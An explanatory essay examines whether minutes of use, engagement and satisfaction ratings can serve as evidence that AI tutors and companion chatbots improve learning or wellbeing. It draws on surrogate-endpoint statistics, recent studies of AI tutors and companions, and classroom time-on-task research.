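# Is time on task valid evidence that an AI tutor or companion helps?

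## What do usage and satisfaction figures record, and what are they used to claim?

An AI tutor is software built on a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce text) that teaches or coaches a learner through conversation. Some tutors serve a single university course. Others are settings in a general chatbot, such as Study Mode in OpenAI's ChatGPT or Guided Learning in Google's Gemini. An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for company, friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples, but any chatbot used this way counts, whatever its maker intended. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users, applies the term to socially or emotionally involved exchanges in which people perceive the chatbot as a human-like partner. By that standard, a general-purpose assistant is a companion to someone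 who confides in it every night.

Makers of AI tutors and companions commonly report usage figures, such as minutes, session length, messages sent and the share of users who come back, and satisfaction figures, such as star ratings. Researchers report the same figures, sometimes because they have no other data yet. It is easy to go from these figures to claiming that the tool helps, meaning that a tutor's users learn or that a companion's users feel or live better.

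### What a log or a rating contains

Time on task is the time a person spends working on the intended activity. Software rarely measures this directly. It usually logs the time between clicks, so a student who leaves the tutor open while watching a video increases the logged time but not the time on task. Engagement is a broader term for any observable use, such as minutes, sessions, messages, clicks and return visits. Cognitive engagement is mental effort on the material, which researchers infer from what learners do, such as whether they attempt a step before asking for it. Satisfaction is the user's own rating of the tool or session.

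Even a simple count of sessions depends on how researchers decide where one session ends and the next begins. *Not All Students Engage Alike* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of an AI tutor in 200 classes at ten universities and colleges. Students had no clear way to start or end a session, so the researchers started a new one after 15 minutes of inactivity, then used a language model to split sessions further by topic. This produced 113,255 sessions from 188,463 exchanges.

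Of the 11,406 students in those classes, 60.8% used the tutor at least once, and the median user had five sessions in the semester. The researchers had picked the classes with the highest adoption, so use would probably be lower in a typical class. The number of active students peaked early and then fell, while the average number of sessions per active student rose. A maker could truthfully advertise that rising average while the tutor was losing users. Usage totals also did not reflect differences in how students used the tutor. Students at highly selective universities did not use it significantly more or less than the others, but 19.4% of their sessions were what Chen and colleagues call deep, with long exchanges and questions aimed at understanding, compared with 12.4% elsewhere.

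Usage records can also be incomplete, and more so for some courses than for others. In *Fluency Without Evidence*, Zahra, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked students in two graduate courses to submit transcripts of their sessions with an AI teaching partner. Nine of the 104 submissions contained nothing retrievable, and 20 of the remaining 95 files, all from the same course, did not show who had written what.

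### The outcome, and the unit for comparing outcomes

The outcome is the benefit someone claims for the tool. For a tutor, it is what a learner can do alone, which calls for an unaided test, meaning one taken without the AI. For a companion, it is a person's loneliness, mood, daily functioning and ties to other people. Researchers can measure these outcomes. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomised trial that followed chatbot users over time, measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

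The last two items on that list make minutes of use especially hard to interpret for companions. According to *Human 2.0?*, a narrative review, people spend nearly four times as long with AI companions as with chatbots like ChatGPT. That would be equally consistent with a product that comforts people and one they struggle to put down. Anyone who reads the figure as good news is using it as a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the outcome because it is quicker or cheaper to obtain. Some proxies are sound, but the conditions that make them sound need a separate argument.

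Tests and questionnaires use different units, so researchers convert effects into standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around their average. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.1 SD moves a student from the middle of the group to above about 54% of it. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) used SDs to put engagement measures on one scale, because some instructors had tracked attendance and others homework completion or time on the course website. The estimated effect of the AI on engagement was −0.07 SD, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from −0.35 to 0.20. That range includes zero, so the researchers report no detectable effect, but the data also fit a modest rise or a larger fall.

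### Four claims

Usage and satisfaction figures turn up in support of four claims, and the evidence that each one needs is different.

| Claim | Evidence that can carry it |
|---|---|
| People used it | Logs of minutes, sessions, messages or return visits |
| People liked it | Ratings or surveys, along with the share of users who answered |
| People who used it more did better | Use and an outcome for the same people, such as weekly minutes and unaided test scores |
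| Using it made them better off | The outcome for people with the tool and for comparable people without it |

Log data and star ratings can't support claims beyond the second row, however much is collected, because neither measures an outcome. They can still show whether a change to the product affects how long people use it. If a company randomly assigns half its users to version A and the rest to version B, and the B group stays longer, then B caused the longer stay, but the result doesn't show whether staying longer was good for anyone.

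Adding an outcome measure to usage figures raises a different problem, selection, because people who choose to use a tool a lot differ beforehand from people who use it little. A student who logs an hour a week may already have been more diligent, and a person who talks to a companion until two in the morning may have been lonely before installing it. Selection can therefore make a tutor look better than it is and a companion look worse, so a link between dose (the amount of use, usually in minutes per week) and outcome doesn't show what the tool did.

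Random assignment deals with selection bias by letting chance decide who is offered the tool, so that the groups differ at the start only by luck. The assignment effect, also known as intention to treat, keeps this advantage by comparing everyone offered the tool with everyone not offered it, whether or not they used it. Suppose a school has 1,000 students, offers a tutor to 500 of them by lot, and 150 take it up. Comparing those 150 with the 500 who got no offer would bring back selection bias, because the 150 all chose to use the tutor, while the 500 include students who would have turned it down. Counting the non-users does make the measured effect smaller. If the 150 gain 0.2 SD each and the other 350 gain nothing, the assignment effect is only 0.06 SD.

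The answer also depends on what people without the tool do with their time. An hour with a tutor may replace an hour with a textbook or an hour of television, and an evening with a companion may replace a phone call to a sister. Displacement is whatever the person gives up. Some experiments, called deactivation studies, examine displacement by having randomly chosen users of a product stop using it for a set period.

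### The case for counting minutes

The best argument for usage figures, as the dilution example shows, is that a tool cannot help people who never open it. Nearly four in ten of the students Chen and colleagues studied never opened theirs. When a trial finds no benefit, the logs also help show whether the tool was ineffective or unused.

Usage and satisfaction figures are inexpensive to collect, available immediately and cover every user, while a test taken without the AI tutor takes up class time and a loneliness questionnaire reaches only those who agree to fill it in. These advantages matter a good deal for new tools. *Mapping Technologies, Support Functions, Evaluation Outcomes, and Safety Governance*, a review of support chatbots for people with cancer, found that acceptability, user experience and engagement were reported more often than clinical or safety outcomes, and argues that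 this is appropriate for pilot and feasibility studies. That seems right, as long as nobody later cites the pilot figures as proof of benefit.

### Four papers with engagement as a main result

Simmhan and Kulkarni (2025), in *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education*, made an AI agent the primary instructor in a cloud computing course at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. The class had 17 students (18 in one passage of the paper). A second language model read each student's transcript and measured the share of the week's subtopics the student touched on, the depth of discussion on a scale from 0 to 3, and the number of words per message. Between two weeks of material, median subtopic coverage fell from 52.5% to 31.0%, depth rose from 1.33 to 2.06, and messages grew from 48 to 54 words.

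Simmhan and Kulkarni interpret this as a move from broad exploration to deeper inquiry. But they also report that students often spent so long on the first subtopics that they had no time for the later ones, which could explain the change more simply. The two weeks also covered different material. They state that engagement alone does not guarantee learning, and they leave the comparison with the course's closed-book quizzes to later work. Yet they write in the abstract that the findings demonstrate how such agents can foster reflective learning, a claim that belongs in the bottom row of the table.

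*The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test of engagement to a tutor for beginning programmers at the University of California, Berkeley. Using 10,235 code submissions, a language model judged whether each sentence of the tutor's feedback influenced the student's next edit and whether the student applied it correctly. The study compared two versions of the tutor from different years. The newer version targets common misconceptions, and students acted on 9 to 21 percentage points more of its feedback on every assignment. Correct application improved clearly on the first two assignments, did not change significantly on two others and fell slightly on one.

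Uptake of feedback, meaning whether students apply it, is a closer measure of learning than minutes spent, but it can still mislead. Students applied the newer tutor's feedback correctly 79% of the time when it gave away the answer and 53% when it did not, a difference Niousha and colleagues attribute to copying. They also found that uptake was associated with higher helpfulness ratings, though their statistical models barely predict the ratings. Part of that association comes from the rating scale, whose top option was "helpful, all fixed". They do not treat helpfulness as a sign of learning, and they state that they did not assess longer-term learning.

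Some mental-health research also uses engagement as its main outcome. In *Talking to an AI Mirror*, Shirvani, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to address the problem that people abandon digital mental-health programmes before these have had time to work. They built "self-clone" chatbots that imitate the user's writing style and pose as the user's future self. They randomly assigned 180 people with mild concerns to one of two self-clones or to an ordinary counsellor chatbot, for one conversation of about ten minutes. The main result came from a questionnaire on emotional and cognitive engagement. The study did not measure whether anyone felt better afterwards, and the paper concedes that greater engagement does not guarantee better mental health.

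Across everyone assigned, engagement did not differ significantly between the three chatbots, and self-clone users averaged slightly less than the others (22.4 against 23.4). The self-clone had an advantage only after the analysis dropped the 56 of its 120 users who found it unconvincing. Shirvani and colleagues asked about believability after the conversation, and people who had enjoyed the chat may well have been more likely to call it believable. The comparison is therefore between a filtered group and an unfiltered one, a problem the assignment effect avoids by including everyone assigned.

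Some papers assess engagement without a real student. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed 35 people with teaching experience short excerpts from maths tutoring by humans and by an AI tutor, and had them pick the more engaging one. A language model played the student in every dialogue. The participants preferred the AI tutor on empathy, scaffolding and conciseness, but its lead on engagement was not statistically significant.

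### How many studies measure the outcome

The largest counts of education papers by study design come from a repository at Stanford University. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found 818 papers relevant to schools as of October 2025. About 46% were descriptive, 8% were randomised trials, and 20 papers offered strong causal evidence. The repository had grown to 1,686 papers by the end of June 2026. In their November 2026 update, Walker, Fesler and colleagues accept 52 of these, or about 3%, as strong causal evidence. A paper outside the 52 may still have tested its learners, but without a comparison strong enough to attribute their scores to the tool.

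The clearest count of what researchers measured comes from medical education. *The Forgotten Student* (Pienkowska, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies in which medical students used generative AI. Twenty-three recorded the students' reactions. Sixteen looked at learning, defined broadly to include attitudes as well as knowledge and skill, and the other 11 did not. None followed lasting changes in behaviour. The review had already excluded 110 papers about how well the AI performed.

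Reviews of mental-health chatbots show a similar pattern. *It's Not Only Attention We Need* covers 55 papers on language models in mental health care. Thirty-seven tested technical feasibility, 14 were reviews, opinion pieces or surveys, and 4 assessed any effect on treatment. The effects that counted included adherence, which is itself a measure of use. Of the 27 studies in *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, 3 were randomised trials and 18 had no control group. *Engaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based chatbots in digital health* has a more even split, with 6 studies of clinical efficacy, 8 of engagement and 9 of the quality of the chatbot's text.

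By contrast, *AI-Based Social Connection Interventions of Emerging Categories of Support for Older Adults*, a review of 47 articles on chatbots and social robots, found that researchers assessed loneliness more often than any other outcome, usually with an established scale. Twelve studies reported less loneliness or isolation, and eight reported mixed or non-significant results.

No comparable count seems to exist for companions in general use. The closest source is the review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, which finds more randomised trials of therapeutic chatbots and more interviews and observational studies of companions. It treats dependency-like use and displacement as documented in some groups of users, and the amount of harm companions cause across the population as not yet estimated.

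## When can time spent stand in for learning or wellbeing?

Medicine has the most developed theory of when a quick measurement can replace a slow one. A trial that waits for deaths may take a decade, so researchers often measure a proxy instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size, which they call a surrogate endpoint. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) report in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* that between 17% and 78% of trials have a surrogate as their primary outcome, depending on the disease and the definition.

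Judging a treatment by a substitute measure saves years, but it has sometimes misled doctors badly. Hormone replacement therapy after menopause lowers cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol generally have less heart disease, so many doctors assumed that the therapy protected the heart. A randomised trial then found that it increased cardiac events, as Baker and Kramer (2003) recount in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*. The usual argument from time on task has the same form. It concludes that software raises scores because the software increases time on task and students who spend more time score higher, but both premises can be true even if the software doesn't raise scores.

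### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, asked what a proxy must satisfy before researchers can compare treatments on the proxy and draw conclusions about the outcome. His criterion is that once you know a person's proxy, knowing which treatment the person had tells you nothing more about the outcome. If W is the treatment, S the proxy and Y the outcome, then

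P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

where P(Y | S) means the probability of each outcome given the proxy. (Prentice wrote it for rates of death or disease over time, but the idea is the same.) The proxy must also predict the outcome, since otherwise a treatment could shift the proxy with no consequences for anyone.

For AI tutors, let W be the choice between two tutors, S the hours a student spends and Y the score on an unaided test. The criterion requires students who spent three hours with the first tutor to score the same, on average, as similar students who spent three hours with the second. It therefore assumes that students learn as much from an hour with one tutor as with the other, which is usually what the comparison is meant to test.

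Prentice described himself as "somewhat pessimistic" about how often a proxy would qualify. A treatment can affect the outcome without acting through the proxy, as when a cancer drug shrinks tumours but has lethal side effects. In his other example, a large heart disease trial, the treated group ended up with better blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking habits, but without the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. Tutoring software can affect learning in many ways that don't depend on time spent, such as through the quality of its explanations and how readily it gives away answers.

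Whether a proxy qualifies also depends on the treatments being compared. Prentice thought that smoking histories might serve as a proxy for lung cancer when researchers compare educational programmes, but not when they compare preventive drugs, which don't work by changing how much people smoke. By the same reasoning, time is easiest to defend as a proxy when the change under test works only through time. Suppose a school sends weekly reminders to a random half of the students using a tutor. Both halves use the same software, so extra hours are the most likely explanation for any difference in scores. But students may learn less from the extra hours than from the earlier ones, for example if they log in after a reminder and then do very little.

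### Within one tool and between two

Suppose tool A raises a student's unaided test score by 2 points per hour, and students use it for 3 hours, so they gain 6 points. Tool B raises the score by 1 point per hour, and students use it for 5 hours, so they gain 5. Within each tool, longer use means more learning. But students spend more time on B and learn less, so a school that chose between the tools by time spent would choose the worse one.

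Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) define it as a case where a treatment has a positive effect on the proxy and the proxy has a positive effect on the outcome, but the treatment has a negative effect on the outcome. In the example, the treatment is replacing Tool A with Tool B. They show that the paradox can occur even when the proxy satisfies the formal criteria other statisticians had proposed.

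Baker and Kramer show with a graph that a proxy can correlate perfectly with the outcome within each group, yet the group that does better on the proxy can do worse on the outcome. This can happen when a unit of the proxy corresponds to a larger change in the outcome in one group than in the other. They give the example of adenomas, growths in the bowel that sometimes become cancer. If some adenomas are dangerous and others harmless, a drug could reduce the total mainly by preventing the harmless ones. Time with a tutor is similarly mixed, since an hour might include fifty minutes of attempting problems or ten, depending partly on the tutor's design.

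Comparing tools by time spent requires evidence that people learn more from the tools they use longer. A correlation between hours and learning across individual students doesn't show this, and more data of the same kind wouldn't fix the problem. Suppose three students use Tool A for 1, 3 and 5 hours and gain 2, 6 and 10 points, while three others use Tool B for 3, 5 and 7 hours and gain 3, 5 and 7 points. An analyst who pools all six without recording the tool will find a correlation of about 0.70 between hours and points, where 1 is perfect. Yet Tool B's users spent more time on average (5 hours versus 3) and gained fewer points (5 versus 6).

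### What the hour would otherwise have yielded

So far the example has treated students' time as free. If T is the hours spent, r the return per hour and d what each hour would otherwise have yielded, then

net benefit = T × (r − d)

In the invented example, r is 2 for Tool A and 1 for Tool B. The table shows the net benefit in test points for different values of d, assuming each hour with the tool displaces an hour of something else.

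| Otherwise, each hour would yield | Tool A, 3 hours | Tool B, 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points (television) | 6 | 5 |
| 1 point (rereading notes) | 3 | 0 |
| 1.5 points (a good textbook) | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| 2.5 points (a skilled teacher) | −1.5 | −7.5 |

The usage logs would be identical in every row, so we can't tell from time spent (T) alone how large the benefit is, or whether it is positive or negative. When the student learns less per hour from the tutor (r) than from the textbook it replaces (d), each extra hour leaves the student worse off. The student would probably not notice, because the score still rises with use, only more slowly than it would have with the textbook.

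For a companion, r might be the improvement in loneliness per hour, and d the improvement that the same evening would otherwise have brought. Feelings can't be added up as precisely as test points, but subtracting d still matters. It may be high for someone who would have gone to dinner with friends and close to zero for someone who would have sat alone, so the same hours with the same product could harm the first person and help the second. An average across users can hide this difference. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites work by Ma and colleagues that bounds the share of individuals for whom a favourable proxy can mask harm.

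The return per hour is also unlikely to stay constant. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tutor's return starts at 2 points per hour and falls steadily by half a point with each hour of use, while the alternative returns a constant 0.5 points per hour. The net benefit after T hours is then 1.5T − 0.25T². It peaks at 2.25 points after three hours, when the tutor's return has fallen to that of the alternative. After four hours, further use lowers the score, perhaps because the student is tired or has begun to copy answers. The net benefit is zero after six hours and −4 points after eight. Students who stop after one hour or five hours both end up 1.25 points ahead.

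Some people will continue past the peak, as in models of inconsistent preferences, where people's choices in the moment differ from what they want on reflection. If r falls in this way, a rise in average use could be good if it comes from light users but bad if it comes from heavy ones.

### Selection, reverse causation and optimisation

Differing returns and displacement would break the link between time and benefit even if researchers knew r exactly. But researchers often estimate r from usage logs, and selection distorts that estimate, since the students who log the most hours may be the diligent ones. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They expect the same bias in their own data, because people with plenty of free time use a service more this week and are also more likely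 to be using it months later. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the internet radio service Pandora, statistical adjustments for such differences often gave biased estimates of long-term effects, sometimes with the wrong sign.

With reverse causation, the outcome affects the time spent. A student who can't follow fractions spends longer on the fractions unit, and a lonely person writes more to an AI companion. Long use then goes with bad outcomes, even if every hour helps. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) raises a related caution about a four-week chatbot trial in which people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. The trial randomised the kind of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use, so this association does not show that more use caused the worse outcomes.

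Following people over time can help show whether companion use affects wellbeing, but it doesn't rule out every other cause. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) accounts for people's wellbeing at the start and still finds a small association between sustained companion use and lower wellbeing later, which it links to less interaction with other people. Companion use might be replacing that interaction, but a bereavement or breakup between the two surveys could also explain the result by reducing human contact, increasing companion use and lowering wellbeing.

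Optimising for time spent also makes it a worse stand-in for learning or wellbeing, because it changes why people spend the time. Sigerson and colleagues describe a platform where engagement at 7 days predicts engagement at 60 days. If a team sends every user a notification on day 7, the early figure goes up, but the visits no longer reflect the interest that made them predictive. A school that gives marks for minutes spent with an AI tutor risks the same problem.

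### Validating a proxy across trials

To check whether a proxy can be used to compare treatments, medical researchers can collect many randomised trials that measured both the proxy and the outcome. For each trial, they estimate the treatment's effects on the proxy and the outcome, then plot the two effects as a single point. If the points lie close to a line, the effect on the proxy in a new trial of the same kind predicts the effect on the outcome. The usual summary is R², the share (from 0 to 1) of the variation in outcome effects that the proxy effects account for.

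In breast cancer, a proxy can predict which patients will do well without predicting how much a treatment will help them. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses pathological complete response, which means that no invasive cancer remains at surgery after drug treatment. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those who reached it had less than half the rate of later events such as recurrence or death (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Yet a treatment's effect on the response rate barely predicted its effect on those later events, with an R² across trials of only 0.03. Disease-free survival was a much better proxy for overall survival in trials of drugs for HER2-positive breast cancer, with an R² of 0.85 across eight trials.

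A validated proxy can also stop working. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time before the disease progresses was an excellent proxy for survival across 10 trials (R² of 0.98), but in a later analysis of 22 trials the R² was 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the growing choice of treatments after progression may have weakened the link. Doctors also react to the proxy, for example by giving stronger treatment to patients whose tumours respond poorly. Schools could see the same effect if teachers watch a dashboard of minutes and give extra help to students with low totals, because those students' scores would then depend partly on the extra help.

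Health agencies that decide which treatments to fund rank the evidence that a proxy can stand in for an outcome. The framework in *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* places biological plausibility lowest, an association between proxy and outcome across individuals above it, and an association between treatment effects on the two across trials at the top. It is obviously plausible that time on task leads to learning, and studies of individual learners can supply the middle level of evidence. The top level would require a set of randomised trials of comparable tutors, each reporting both time and unaided test scores.

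Even with such a set, a simple regression across trials can mislead. If chance puts slightly more diligent students in one group, that group will have both more minutes and higher scores, and an analyst may mistake this shared noise for a link between the treatment effects. Sigerson and colleagues point out that researchers can expose the problem by reshuffling who counts as treated, because strong relationships between the measures still appear even though no treatment effect remains. One remedy is to split each experiment at random and estimate the effect on the proxy from one half and the effect on the outcome from the other, so that their errors are independent.

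### The surrogate index

Few organisations have dozens of long trials. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) offers a method that needs only one experiment, which can be short, and a separate set of records. The experiment shows how a treatment changes several early measures. The records link those measures to the long-term outcome but don't show who received the treatment. Researchers use the records to predict the average outcome for each combination of early measures and background characteristics. This prediction is the surrogate index. They then compare the average index between the treated and untreated groups in the experiment. In the simplest case, they multiply the effect on each early measure by its regression coefficient and add up the results.

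The method depends on three assumptions:

- Treatment in the experiment is as good as random, given the background characteristics (unconfoundedness).
- The early measures and background characteristics together satisfy Prentice's criterion (surrogacy).
- The early measures predict the outcome in the same way in the records as in the experiment (comparability).

Random assignment satisfies the unconfoundedness assumption. Researchers cannot test the other assumptions with the two data sets, because neither records both treatment and long-term outcome for the same person. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) adds that surrogacy can fail even when the treatment affects the outcome only through the early measures. An unmeasured trait that affects both the early measures and the outcome is enough to make it fail, and motivation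 is an obvious candidate in education.

When time is the only early measure, the index predicts a gain in the invented example, although the true effect of switching from Tool A to Tool B is a loss of 1 point. The switch adds 2 hours, and in the pooled data on six students, each extra hour is associated with about 0.95 more points, so the index predicts a gain of 1.9 points. Records from Tool A alone would predict a gain of 4 points, and records from Tool B alone would predict a gain of 2.

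Athey and colleagues recommend combining several early measures because a single one can mislead. They give the example of a clickbait advertisement, which raises clicks without raising interest in the product. Combining clicks with time on the website would reduce the error, but might not remove it. An evaluation of a tutor might combine time on task with the share of steps that students attempt before asking for help, and their accuracy on later problems.

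Their main test used a job-training programme in California with nine years of follow-up. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and estimated them from early results there and records at three other sites. With six quarters of data, the estimate came close to the programme's actual effect on average employment over the nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller. They propose building a library of indices that have passed such tests for particular kinds of programme.

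Technology companies have run similar checks, with a different outcome. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that an index based on 14 days of Netflix data led to the same statistical conclusion as the measured effects at day 63 about 95% of the time. But the index identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that the 63-day results would have supported launching. Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement that short-term and long-term effects usually have the same sign, but also that an index works well only for experiments of the same class and that there is no substitute for a well-run long experiment.

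Li, Nath and colleagues at Meta (2026) trained a model to predict whether a chatbot's user would come back within six hours (*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*). They used its scores to forecast engagement over seven days in randomised experiments on a deployed assistant. In eight experiments run after the method was fixed, the forecasts covered 113 comparisons and were never in the wrong direction when both forecast and result were clear. To validate the same scores as a proxy for wellbeing, Meta would have to measure users' wellbeing in those experiments.

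## How closely does time on task follow learning in classrooms and in logs?

The tutors in the invented examples had a known return per hour. Education researchers have been trying to measure the real one for decades, at first by watching children in classrooms and more recently from the logs of learning software. Much of this work goes back to a model of school learning that John Carroll published in 1963, which Educational Psychology Interactive's *Overview of Classroom Processes* gives as

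school learning = f(time spent / time needed)

where f means that learning depends on the ratio. By time spent Carroll did not mean elapsed time. He meant the time a pupil actually works at learning, which depends on opportunity (the time the teacher makes available) and perseverance (the share of it for which the pupil stays on task).

How much a student learns depends as much on the time they need as on the time they spend. Suppose Anna needs two hours to learn to add fractions and spends two, while Ben needs five hours and spends four. Ben has worked twice as long as Anna and learned less, although every hour helped him. A good tutor can also reduce the time needed, so its users may master fractions in three hours instead of five and log fewer minutes.

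### From the timetable to the pupil

Scheduled time, also called allocated time, is what the timetable gives to a subject. Instructional time leaves out routine procedures, moving between activities and dealing with behaviour. Engaged time is the part during which a particular pupil attends to the work, and it is what most researchers mean by time on task. *Improving Teaching by Increasing "Academic Learning Time"* (Fisher, Marliave and Filby, 1979) defines academic learning time as engaged time on tasks that the pupil performs with high success. Education Northwest's *Educational Time Factors* also excludes tasks that are too easy, since a pupil can get every answer right on last year's material.

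Much of the time that schools schedule does not become academic learning time. In an illustration from Educational Psychology Interactive, an average school schedules 165 minutes a day for basic skills. Pupils are engaged for 60% of that, or 99 minutes, and only about 50 minutes count as academic learning time. A school one standard deviation above average on each measure schedules 27% more time (210 minutes), but its pupils get more than twice as much academic learning time (111 minutes).

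Fisher and colleagues assessed six pupils from each of 25 second-grade and 21 fifth-grade classes in reading and maths in October, December and May. Daily maths time in second grade ranged from about 25 to about 60 minutes across classes, and average engagement in a class ranged from about 50% to nearly 90%. Scheduled time, engagement and success rate were all associated with higher achievement, but pupils who spent more of their time on tasks they mostly failed learned less. Some of those pupils may have been struggling for other reasons. Still, the result suggests that measuring attention alone is not enough, because a child may be fully engaged in work that is far too hard.

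*The Variable Relationship Between On-Task Behavior and Learning* (2016), by Godwin, Seltman and colleagues, describes a 1981 study in which Nancy Karweit and Robert Slavin observed maths lessons in 18 elementary classrooms. They recorded scheduled time, instructional time, engaged time and the rate of engagement (engaged time divided by instructional time). In second and third grade, engaged time and the rate of engagement predicted scores on a standardised test, but scheduled and instructional time did not. In fourth and fifth grade, none of the four measures did. Karweit and Slavin followed only six pupils per class, about 108 in all, so they could easily have missed a modest link among the older pupils. The minutes a school books for a piece of software are scheduled time, which did not predict scores in either age group.

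Researchers have defined time in many ways, from seconds of eye contact to years of schooling, so conflicting results are unsurprising. In *The elusive relationship between time on-task and learning*, Godwin, Seltman and colleagues (2021) asked whether using one measure, based on observing individual pupils, would give more consistent results. They studied 356 pupils in 19 classrooms, from kindergarten to fourth grade. Trained observers attended two maths lessons in each class and watched the pupils in turn, for up to 20 seconds at a time and about 15 times each per lesson. A pupil looking at the teacher or the materials counted as on task. The learning score combined report cards and standardised tests, and compared each pupil with classmates.

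On average, pupils were on task in 75% of the observations, with individuals ranging from 27% to 100%. After adjustment for gender, grade and type of school, a pupil who was on task 20 percentage points more often scored 0.20 SD higher. The correlation was 0.138, so time on task accounted for 1.9% of the variation in learning scores. The earlier studies that Godwin and colleagues reviewed reported correlations from −0.23, where more time was associated with lower achievement, to 0.78.

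The results also differed by classroom. More time on task went with higher scores in 11 classes and lower scores in eight. Godwin and colleagues suspect that teaching quality or other features of the classroom alter the link, but chance may explain much of the spread. Even if the true correlation were 0.14 in every class, with about 19 pupils in each, we would expect negative slopes in five or six of the 19 classes. Only one class's slope, which was positive, stayed statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

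Part of the link's weakness must come from the measures. A child can look at the board without thinking about the lesson, and a report card reflects years of learning at school and at home, not two maths lessons. The link was somewhat stronger in a laboratory study by Godwin and Fisher that tested pupils immediately after the lesson. Time off task accounted for about 10% of the variation in their scores, but it no longer predicted scores significantly once the researchers controlled for verbal IQ, working memory and similar traits. The more attentive children also had better memory and language, so this is another selection effect.

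Another possible explanation is that pupils differ in how much time they need to learn, which is the denominator in Carroll's model. In a 2016 paper on the same classrooms, Godwin and colleagues suggested that struggling pupils may need a great deal of time on task to reach average scores, while high achievers do well with little. A class with many of both could show no link between time on task and scores, or a negative one, even if every child benefited from paying attention.

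### What fills the minutes

How much a student learns in an hour also depends on the activity. Carvalho, McLaughlin and Koedinger (2017), in *Is there an explicit learning bias?*, compared reading with practice activities that gave feedback and hints, among 783 students in a 12-week online psychology course. By their figures, raising quiz scores by one standard deviation took 13.8 hours a week of reading or 1.5 hours a week of activities. Koedinger and others had earlier called this advantage of practice the doer effect.

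The direction is clear, but these hours do not follow from the regression in the same paper, because they are close to the average student's total time rather than the extra time that goes with an extra SD. In the regression, students 1 SD above average in activity time (about 12.5 more hours over the whole course) scored 0.39 SD higher on the quizzes, while those 1 SD above average in reading time (about 90 more hours) scored 0.11 SD higher. An hour of activities therefore went with roughly 25 times the gain of an hour of reading, rather than nine times. In a second course, on computing, the same calculation gives a ratio of only about two.

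Carvalho and colleagues state that their data cannot establish cause. Students chose how to study, and those who did the exercises may have been more motivated. Either way, a course that reported only total hours would hide the difference between reading and doing exercises. The average psychology student spent 157 hours reading and 14 hours on activities, so reading made up more than 90% of the total.

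Michael Asher and Paulo Carvalho held time on task fixed and varied what people did with it, in a study that Carnegie Mellon University describes in *Reflection Prompts Can Slow Down Learning, CMU Study Shows*. Adults spent eight minutes learning the programming language Python with an AI-based tool. Some went straight from one short exercise to the next, with AI-generated feedback on each answer. Others had to compare their code with a corrected version after each exercise and type out what had gone wrong and why. The second group attempted fewer problems and learned no more, and in some comparisons less. Time on task could not have revealed this difference, because it was the same for both groups. Researchers often count explaining one's mistakes as cognitive engagement, yet here more of it did not help. However, eight minutes is very short, and reflection might help more over a term.

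Students can also spend time on practice software without learning much. One way is to game the system, which means getting through exercises by exploiting the software instead of thinking, for example by clicking through hints until the answer appears or trying each option in turn. Gurung, Borchers and colleagues (2025), in *Starting Seatwork Earlier as a Valid Measure of Student Engagement*, describe a detector that looks for 19 patterns of action, 13 of which involve timing. A request for help within five seconds of opening a problem, for example, suggests the student did not stop to think. In their study, pupils 1 SD more prone to gaming finished the year with maths scores 0.12 SD lower, after adjustment for the previous year's score.

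A pupil who games the system may look at the screen the whole time, so an observer who judges by gaze would record every minute as on task. The pupil's count of completed problems, which some makers report alongside minutes, would also look excellent. Gaming is even quicker with an AI tutor, because the pupil can ask for the answer.

Wheel-spinning means practicing a skill for a long time without reaching the level of mastery at which the software would move on. In Carroll's terms, the student now needs so much time with this material that more of the same is unlikely to be enough. Students who wheel-spin are often making a sincere effort, but hardly any of the time they add would qualify as academic learning time. Wheel-spinning can also accompany low effort, as in earlier work that Gurung and colleagues cite, where students who put little effort into reading hints were more likely to wheel-spin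 on their assignments.

### How a log becomes a number of minutes

Observers are expensive, so most figures on software use come from logs of events, such as opening a page or submitting an answer. Analysts calculate minutes by subtracting the time of each event from the time of the next, and they have to decide how to treat long gaps.

Suppose a student's log shows events at 19:00, 19:04, 19:50 and 20:02. During the 46-minute gap, the student may have been working on a difficult problem or eating dinner. Analysts often cap the time they count for each gap.

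| Rule | 19:00 to 19:04 | 19:04 to 19:50 | 19:50 to 20:02 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 4 | 46 | 12 | 62 minutes |
| 30-minute cap | 4 | 30 | 12 | 46 minutes |
| 10-minute cap | 4 | 10 | 10 | 24 minutes |

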